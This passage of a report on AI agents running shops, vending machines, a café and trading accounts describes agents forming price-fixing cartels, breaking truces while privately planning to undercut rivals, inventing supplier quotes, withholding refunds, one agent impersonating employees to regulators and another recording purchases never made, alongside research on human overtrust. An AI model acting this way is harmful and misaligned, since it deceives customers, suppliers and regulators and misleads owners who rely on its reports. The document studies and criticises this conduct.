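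The rest of the round was similar. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report it to the site's management, then cut its own prices. Sol asked the management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed that each agent sell different products, and once turned down a new price floor because it might break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Later it offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting the others on the most profitable products.

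Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 said nothing about it for a week while both rivals continued to undercut Kimi K3's prices. These counts would be more informative with the number of truces each model made, since a model that made more truces had more opportunities to break one.

Opus 5 also started selling wholesale without being told to, offering other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. It invented offers from its suppliers' competitors to get better terms.

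### Cartels in the Claude family

Fable 5 had behaved similarly in June. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor was quoting less, and it planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could control. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Part of the explanation is that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But its rate of coordination per email was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

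Andon Labs also ran tests in its other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 10% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.10). The Arena results point in the same direction, which makes a real difference more likely than these runs alone would suggest.

Andon Labs found price-fixing in Opus 4.8's runs, though less than in earlier models, and no deception or power-seeking. In one case, the model raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% under such an agreement and later wrote approvingly that the collusion had held. When it refused to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

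### What the balance leaves out

This conduct shows up in the final balance only as profit. The simulation has no competition authority or court, and it stops at the end of the year, before a cheated customer could warn others or a supplier could learn that the rival quote never existed. A real owner would still face those risks the next year.

An agent may gain little by withholding refunds. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, TechRepublic reports. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. Compared with Sol, it saved about $108 a run, or 1.5% of its balance in the July round.

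If ignoring customers carried even a 2% chance of losing the site and a $7,000 balance, the expected loss would be $140, which is more than the saving. The agent would still look better in most tests, because they would include the saving but no penalty.

Unscrupulous tactics did not reliably win either. Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and still finished first, though it had proposed and broken the first price floor. Fable 5 came last despite its cartels. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The article's source is a post citing Andon Labs' results by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5.

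Profit and honesty seem to have moved in opposite directions for part of the Claude family. Opus 4.7 earned a lot and deceived people, while Opus 4.8 earned less and didn't deceive them. Removing the business training could account for both changes. But Fable 5 had low earnings like Opus 4.8 and still showed much of Opus 4.7's behaviour, so high profit and deception don't have to go together.

Tests of honesty might predict this part of sound judgment better than tests of coding. MASK measures how often a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The model underlying Fable 5 lied less often on this test than Opus 4.7 but more often than Opus 4.8. Andon Labs also found Opus 4.8 the most honest of the three.

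Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour, but in the Arena it broke more truces than either of its rivals. The two results are compatible, because the audit covers a wide range of situations, while the Arena tests one that combines a demand for profit, rivals and weak supervision. An owner who plans to put an agent in a similar situation should give more weight to the Arena result.

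Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 has a section on Vending-Bench, but the card for Opus 5 doesn't, and neither does the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September.

### "Maximize your profits"

A common reply is that shopkeeper agents that cheat are following their instructions, and that their owners should have written better ones. The Vending-Bench instructions are to do whatever it takes to increase the bank balance. In the Arena, agents must maximise their profits relative to their rivals', and the prompt includes a warning that the less profitable ones "will be shut down".

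The reply is somewhat persuasive, particularly for the Arena. An agent whose goal is relative profit can gain by harming its rivals. If it makes a move that loses it $100 but loses each of its two rivals $300, it improves its position against both. A business that cared only about its own earnings would never make that move. The site's management also answered every complaint with the same automatic message and took no action, so the agents had good reason to think nobody would enforce the rules.

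The prompt doesn't explain the differences between models, however. GPT-5.5 worked under the same kind of instruction and never accepted a cartel. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs pushed it to, so it evidently didn't treat the prompt as permission for everything. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, since quiet price-fixing is harder to spot than fraud, but one refusal is weak evidence for this.

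Two agents recognised a legal problem rather than overlooking it, so better knowledge of the law would not have prevented their lapses in judgment. Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Opus 5 recognised that a price floor might be illegal, but at other times proposed floors or a division of products.

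Owners do give instructions like these, though in milder words. An owner who tells an agent to raise profits normally expects it to obey the law without being told, as they would a human manager. The Arena shows that some capable models don't reliably do this, but it can't show how they would behave if the owner told them to obey the law.

### Believing that nobody is real

The other reply is that the models knew or suspected they were in a simulation. Lying to an imaginary supplier harms nobody, and people who rob banks in video games are usually honest in real life. The refund that Claude Fable considered withholding, mentioned in the first section, is an example.

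A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse because it thinks the victims are imaginary, but it may also behave better because someone could be grading it. Opus 4.8 turned down one offer of collusion because it was "risky and probably against the rules", and at other times it considered what punishments the designers might have built in.

An owner who expects an agent to treat real people better than simulated ones needs an agent that can tell a real business from a simulation. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that nobody has shown models can do this. A UK AI Security Institute test in Anthropic's Fable 5 card gives some idea of the difficulty. The institute showed the underlying model pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was which. The model answered correctly 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

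That was the best result of the four models tested, but the model still got about one pair in six wrong. The records came from AI research work, not from shops, and the model had been asked to look for the difference. An agent on a busy trading day, dealing with a supplier it knows only through emails, may have less evidence to judge by. If it wrongly decides that a customer isn't real, that customer doesn't get the refund.

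## Real shops and user-funded trading accounts

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also put agents in charge of shops with real customers. The first, in early 2025, was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

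In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the agent's instructions. The agent had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

### The first shop

Claudius lost money, and its net worth fell most sharply because of metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking costs, so it sold many cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

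Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, which meant that an item had to be marked up by a third over cost to break even. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

None of these mistakes involved difficult reasoning. Anthropic blames them on a lack of good business tools and on the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to grant requests.

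Other machines did little better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by agents on six models. The machines' sales came to just over $14,000, but none made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly intervened.

An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. That deal created a debt more than three times the total sales of all seven machines. During the same promotion, the agent agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. The agent calculated that it had taken on about $493,000 of costs against $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled the orders.

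Another agent agreed to sell MacBooks for $5 each after people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile. No order went out, because a person had to complete every purchase. The recorded losses are therefore much smaller than those the agents agreed to. But customers at these offices tried to fool the agents several times a day, which few ordinary shops face.

### How the shop stopped losing money

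Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a much healthier business. Claudius switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Losing weeks became rare.

Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed many things besides the model. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It had to research costs and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Many employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the improvement came from the stronger models.

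The chief executive probably contributed little. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite the chief executive.

The agents still had poor judgment about unfamiliar deals. An employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, and Seymour Cash drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose above that, the shop would pay the difference, with no upper limit. If the price had doubled, the shop would have owed $260. Neither agent objected until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

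Claudius still had no way to pay for goods itself, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

### The newspaper's machine

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal let Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, describes the trial in an account carried by the Greek site To Vima. The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was strict with its first few customers. Then Stern opened the Slack channel to nearly 70 journalists.

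After one person exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius, it announced a day of free goods. Another person cited an invented company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, so it set every price to zero. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

Human approval didn't prevent this. According to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, a person approved purchases at first, and Claudius could later place orders of up to $80 on its own. A PlayStation 5 costs far more than $80, so a person presumably approved that purchase, and an approval step limits losses only if the approver is willing to refuse.

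After a week, Anthropic installed the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version turned down special requests for a while. Then a journalist produced forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. Seymour Cash eventually accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

The comparison is unusually direct because the newsroom received much the same set-up that Anthropic was using in its own offices. The model's benchmark scores were the same in both places, but its results depended heavily on how hard customers tried to exploit it. The newsroom was a harsher setting than most shops because Anthropic had invited the journalists to find weaknesses. Still, a business that handles money will attract people with stronger motives to exploit it than getting free snacks.

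Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, contrasts Claudius's losses with the roughly $8,000 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in Vending-Bench 2 a few months later, but both the model and the customers were different.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave Luna a debit card, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna chose the stock and hired the staff.

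People kept some control. Andon Labs staff approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise, and the company formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, the account had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and described revenue as far below the cost of running the AI model.

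The true loss is probably more than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, which would leave only $2,500 of the fall in the displayed balance for all other costs. If sales didn't even cover the cost of the model, they can't have covered stock and wages too, so the displayed balance must leave out some costs.

Luna made some of the same errors as the simulated shopkeepers. It ordered far too many candles and had trouble with work schedules. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. According to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), Luna dismissed the employee only after Andon Labs prompted it to review the record, and it left the dismissal conversation to a person.

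Luna seems to track its cash better than earlier agents did. In PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Petersson recalls that the vending agents kept buying because they didn't understand how close they were to bankruptcy. Luna's slow decline over five months is more consistent with better cash tracking than a collapse within days, like the newsroom's, would be.

Not all of the loss reflects Luna's judgment. The founders chose the premises and took on $270,000 of rent over three years, so the shop needs a profit of about $250 a day before rent just to cover it. A human manager might have failed there too, and there is no similar human-run shop to compare it with.

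### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café opened the same month under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona found suppliers, set prices, hired staff, managed the accounts and applied for food permits, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

Mona, the AI agent running the cafe, ordered poorly from the start. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. These purchases cost little, but they show that Mona bought stock without checking whether the cafe could use it.

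In a more serious lapse, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This cost no money at the time, so an owner who looked only at the accounts would have missed the legal risk.

The café earned 44,000 kronor (about $4,660) in its first two weeks, or $333 a day. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten purchases would have to average $33 each to match the early daily revenue. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café earned, before counting rent, wages or ingredients.

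Some of the early sales probably came from curiosity about an AI manager, and those would have faded under any management. But if an agent costs as much to run as the business takes in, it is a poor choice for that business, however good its decisions are.

### 3,505 accounts with real ether

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes a much larger test with real money. From 26 February to 18 March 2026, users of the DX Terminal Pro system put ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts called vaults. Each vault had an agent that traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mostly on online attention. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model.

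Users set five sliders for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. They could also write a strategy in plain language. About every five minutes, the agent had to choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. It traded only about 4% of the time.

The median vault finished with 49% of its starting value, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Across the fleet, users deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. That total is much better than the typical user's result, which may be because larger vaults lost less than small ones or because a few large gains offset many losses.

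Fees made it hard to trade at a profit. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying a token and selling it at the same price lost 4.5%. Fifteen such round trips with the whole balance would halve an account. The organisers deliberately set a high fee and periodically eliminated the weakest token, so these losses don't indicate what the agents would lose in an ordinary market. However, an agent could have avoided the fees by not trading, and a prudent one would have needed a strong reason for each trade.

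The agents also tended to buy together. On 1 March, 1,544 vaults, or 45% of those active, bought the same token within an hour. Separate vaults gave users little protection against a shared mistake, because the same model made the decisions in all of them.

Results also varied with how owners used their agents. Of the 87 owners who used only the controls and never chatted with their agent, 41% made a profit, well above the overall rate. But these owners chose not to chat, so they may have differed from the others in experience or caution.

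### The later fleet and human traders

The same research group's next system, DXAP, let users create agents that traded perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no expiry date and usually involve leverage. It used live prices from the Hyperliquid exchange. Most accounts held $10,000 of simulated money, though a few users traded small amounts of real money.

The researchers compared the agents with a sample of people trading on the same exchange, over the four days or the week up to 15 August 2026:

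| Measure | Agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trades that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per completed trade | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Positions that bet on a rise | about 78% | about 60% |
| Median position size, as a share of the account | 9.6% | 2.2% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

Chance could easily produce the nine-point gap in winning trades. The agents completed 353 trades in the four days, and same-day trades aren't independent. Treating them as independent would make the gap 3.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce, but the 2.5-fold correction mentioned earlier reduces it to about 1.4.

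The gap in profitable accounts is too wide for that correction to close. But the comparison covers only one week, and agents that mostly bet on rising prices would all do badly if the market fell. The human sample also came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost their money and quit.

The fleet's losses over a longer period are more convincing. From 8 June to 26 July, it lost $217,000, mostly in simulated money, and would have lost $148,000 even without fees. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulation left out some trading costs. On 12 July, no user was ahead overall.

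Users determined much of the risk. When they named a level of leverage in their written strategy, the agent's actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The two systems handled conflicting instructions differently. In DX Terminal Pro, the sliders limited how much an agent traded even if the written strategy called for more, whereas in DXAP the written strategy often overrode the slider for trading frequency. The same settings could therefore produce very different behaviour in the two systems.

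Other faults came from the agents or the software around them. The screen listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded assets. The agents made 46.5% of their trades in those nine assets, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. They picked the third-ranked gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, though the only important difference was that the fourth wasn't on the list. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later.

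The agents also seemed bad at keeping gains. In 43% of 6,400 positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, yet about half of those positions closed at a loss. This partly reflects hindsight, because nobody knows in advance when a price will peak. Positions also typically lasted only about two hours, so some of the favourable moves may have come after the agent closed the position.

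### Self-reporting and human help

Most of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in the results. Anthropic makes the model that ran its shop. Andon Labs has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, and in September 2026 it began offering a platform for others to run businesses with agents. The researchers who studied the two trading fleets had also built them.

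These companies have published many embarrassing failures, so their reports of losses are fairly credible, but their favourable claims need more support. In June 2026, Petersson told Lichtenberg that with vending machines, "I don't actually think humans can do much better", but gave no financial accounts to support this. The shop and the café are easier to check because both display their finances on screens. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes the café's display.

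Human help makes the agents' own contribution hard to measure. One clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost like running the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". The same clerk sometimes ignored Luna's requests to watch the sales floor instead. If the shop had made a profit, the staff would have deserved some of the credit.

None of the shops ran a strong and a weak model side by side under the same conditions, so they can't show whether higher benchmark scores lead to better management. They are also little help in judging the leading models of late 2026, because most of the detailed evidence comes from older or smaller ones.

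A test at Fortune magazine suggests that some weaknesses have become less common. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters tried to trick Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent, while it bought supplies for the event. It refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, similar to a trick that had worked at the Wall Street Journal. But with so many requests coming in, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies barely arrived in time.

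## Why deployers trust a strong model with unfamiliar work

People who hand money to an agent rarely have a record of how it handles money, so they judge it by its other work. An employer can usually assume that an accountant who can sort out a multinational's books can also balance a shop's till. By the same reasoning, a model that proves theorems and repairs large programs should be able to run a vending machine.

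This can lead to overtrust, which means relying on a system more than its performance on the task warrants. People can also undertrust a system, refusing to use it when it would do the job better than they would.

### From hard problems to easier ones

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) set out the assumptions behind this reasoning in *Human Learning about AI*. An observer assumes that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with task difficulty. The observer therefore treats success at a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure at an easy one as strong evidence of low ability. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same structure.

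The reasoning works for people because they mostly find the same tasks hard. To test whether a model also finds those tasks hard, Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right and the people 67%. But the share of people who failed a problem did not help predict whether the model would fail it, and the model did worse than people on the problems people found easy.

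ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, but the participants' beliefs about it are still of interest. They expected it to do worse on tasks that people find harder. As difficulty rose, the performance they predicted for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply as the performance they predicted for another person, but ChatGPT's actual performance barely changed.

People may even expect more consistency from a model than from a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how another player, either a person or an AI system of similar accuracy, had done. Participants expected the AI's results in the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true correlations were similar.

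Participants also started with high expectations of the AI. Those who received no feedback rated the AI 3.0 points out of 12 higher than themselves, but rated another person only 0.8 points higher. After 16 rounds, participants who received feedback still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on the gaps in AI abilities, offers one reason why intuitions about people mislead deployers about models. It argues that human performance depends on shared abilities, such as noticing that an approach isn't working, and that current models may lack these even where they are superhuman. In its example, a model repeatedly failed to compose a chess endgame, although it could have written code to check the positions. A human programmer has also paid rent and probably been overcharged at some point. A model has read about such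 things, but its skill at code doesn't guarantee that it will act on what it has read.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as highly competent at some tasks and highly error-prone at neighboring ones. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

Benchmark scores are strongly correlated, so a model that beats its rivals at coding tends to beat them at mathematics too. But this doesn't mean that a model that solves a hard problem will also solve a similar but easier one, which is the kind of reliability the owner of an account needs.

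### How much a high score implies

Even when two abilities go together, a very high score on one implies a less extreme level of the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose that coding ability and prudence each follow a bell curve across models, with a correlation of ρ between them. Among models that are z standard deviations above average in coding, prudence averages ρz standard deviations above its own mean, with a spread of √(1 − ρ²). Therefore

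chance of below-average prudence = Φ(−ρz / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. For a model two standard deviations above average in coding, which puts it in the top 2% or so, and a correlation of 0.3, this is Φ(−0.6 / 0.954), or about 26%.

| Correlation | Expected prudence (standard deviations) | Chance of below-average prudence | Chance of being more than one standard deviation below |
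|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.3 | +0.6 | 26% | 5% |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.8 | +1.6 | 0.4% | under 0.001% |

An employer used to correlations like the one in the bottom row would hardly need to check. The money tests gave rough correlations of 0.24 and 0.42, which correspond to chances of about 31% and 18%.

The score helps even less in a choice between two good models. If one model is two standard deviations above average in coding and another is one above, the weaker coder has a 41% chance of being more prudent when the correlation between coding and prudence is 0.3, and a 17% chance when it is 0.8.

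Choosing a model with above-average prudence may not be enough to avoid losses either. Every model in KellyBench lost money on average, so an owner who picked the best one could still have ended the season with less money.

### How people generalise from a model's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations of it on another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

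For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, tells people little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used early responses to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when those changes would happen. BERT predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

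Some of people's inferences were reasonable but wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B answer an economics question about consumer spending, people became more confident that it could do a line of plain arithmetic, but it got the answer wrong. It also correctly tracked players' positions in a football puzzle, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can make a better model worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user trusts it only with arithmetic. Another model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. If its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, the model will get a third of them wrong. The weaker model's user will get no wrong answers.

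To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. With b for a person's belief that the model will be right, the score per question is

b if the model is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong

divided, over all questions, by the highest total possible. A larger α gives more weight to mistakes. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 99 stands for someone who demands 99% confidence. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

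| Confidence needed | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried the largest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when the penalty for mistakes is high, more capable models can do worse on the work people choose for them, because users become overconfident after only brief experience with them.

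The logic of that conclusion is sound, but the measurements support it only weakly. GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% threshold, and at 99% it differed from Alpaca by only 0.013, which may be noise with 500 sampled pairs of questions. The calculation also used beliefs predicted by BERT, and no participant chose what work to give a model.

The score also gives GPT-4 no credit for its main advantage, getting fewer questions wrong, because it is divided by the highest possible total. At 99%, the score is nearly the same as people's average doubt about the questions a model got wrong, which was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The result therefore suggests that people were no better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, which is worrying, but it doesn't suggest that they would have suffered more mistakes with GPT-4.

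All eight models are now out of date, but the habit of generalising may last longer. A small follow-up used chemistry and logic questions to compare predictions about language models with predictions about 15 human test-takers. Participants' confidence was a better guide to the humans' answers than to the models', which suggests that generalising works better for judging people than for judging language models.

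### Trust that carries over between tasks

Later experiments have tested the same habit but have not repeated the comparison between weak and strong models. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated assistant on three kinds of task. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for finding grammar errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer.

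Participants whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task gave an estimate about 3 points higher at the start of the next (4 points in a simpler analysis). Some of this may be optimism, because people who generally trust automation gave higher estimates from the start. But the assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next estimate when the analysis left out participants' own beliefs, so experience carried over.

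Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over as irrational on the grounds that the tasks are unrelated. If a model's abilities on two tasks have a correlation of 0.3 and vary equally, the best prediction for one task moves 3 points for every 10-point difference on the other, which is close to what participants did. Their predictions would have been wrong in this experiment because the researchers had set the accuracies, but participants had no way of knowing that.

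Participants' slow correction afterwards is harder to defend. After seeing a single right or wrong answer, they revised their beliefs only about half as much as their own earlier statements implied they should. Those beliefs drove what they delegated. Participants saw the right answer within moments, but a bad decision by an agent running a business may not become apparent for weeks.

### Predicting what an agent will do with money

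Choices about money often have no single correct answer, so an owner also needs to know what risks the agent will take. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 people to make a series of small economic choices for real payment, and then to predict what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user. The chatbot was GPT-4o, and accurate predictions earned a bonus. Two of the choices were gambles:

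| Gamble | People staked | People predicted for the AI | GPT-4o staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 35% chance to triple the stake | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| 200 tokens, 50% chance to receive 2.5 times the stake | 92 | 97 | 123 |

Both gambles make money on average, but the second is far more favorable. GPT-4o was much more cautious than people with the first and bolder with the second. Participants expected it to behave roughly as they did, and on average they wrongly predicted that it would be bolder than people with the first gamble.

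People also projected their own tastes onto the model. Someone who staked 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would stake about 4 more. Experience with AI tools did not noticeably improve the predictions. When 300 other people predicted what humans would stake, their predictions were off by no more than about 2 tokens on both gambles.

GPT-4o is an old model, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto a model is more likely to persist, because a cautious owner and a bold one who each expect the same model to share their tastes cannot both be right.

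In the paper's theoretical model, a better agent can leave its owner worse off. Suppose an owner loses $100 on an average decision by following a rule of thumb, and the time needed to study each decision properly would be worth more than $100. One agent would lose $441 per decision and an improved version would lose $361. Losses in the model grow with the square of the agent's bias, so an owner who perceives only half the bias expects a quarter of the loss, about $110 or $90. The owner therefore rejects the worse agent but accepts the improved one, and loses $261 more per decision than with the rule of thumb. This result is only theoretical, since the experiment measured predictions and did not let participants delegate.

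### Confident wording and automation bias

An owner who does look at an agent's work sees mostly text, which tends to sound confident. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that readers take a plain statement without a "maybe" as confident. Human raters also often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, so training on their ratings can favour a confident style. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds the problem in other languages as well as English. Barkan and colleagues found that models overestimate their own chances of success, which makes confident wording even more misleading.

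Asking a model for its reasons only partly helps. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources they could check made them rely less on the wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews studies showing that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support a claim. Claude Opus 4.8 talked of "premium positioning" when its overpriced drinks had stopped selling, which would have sounded sensible to anyone who didn't check the sales.

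Displaying an AI's uncertainty can also mislead people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty in fine detail within the text made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without helping them find its errors. Marking uncertainty by the relations between claims led people to click fewer links and do fewer searches of their own.

People who use automated systems also tend to accept the output and discount evidence against it, a tendency known as automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

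Experts are also prone to automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-supported assessments of whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a sample. They changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias, which is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 assessments. The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI contradicted an expert who was right.

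*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and finds much weaker automation bias among experts doing realistic tasks than among online workers with nothing at stake. This is encouraging for a firm whose own accountant checks the agent's work. But bookkeeping has its own difficulty. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes studies in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong figure than to reject a right one. Merely seeing the spreadsheet produce figures made them more confident in it.

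### What people say they trust and what they hand over

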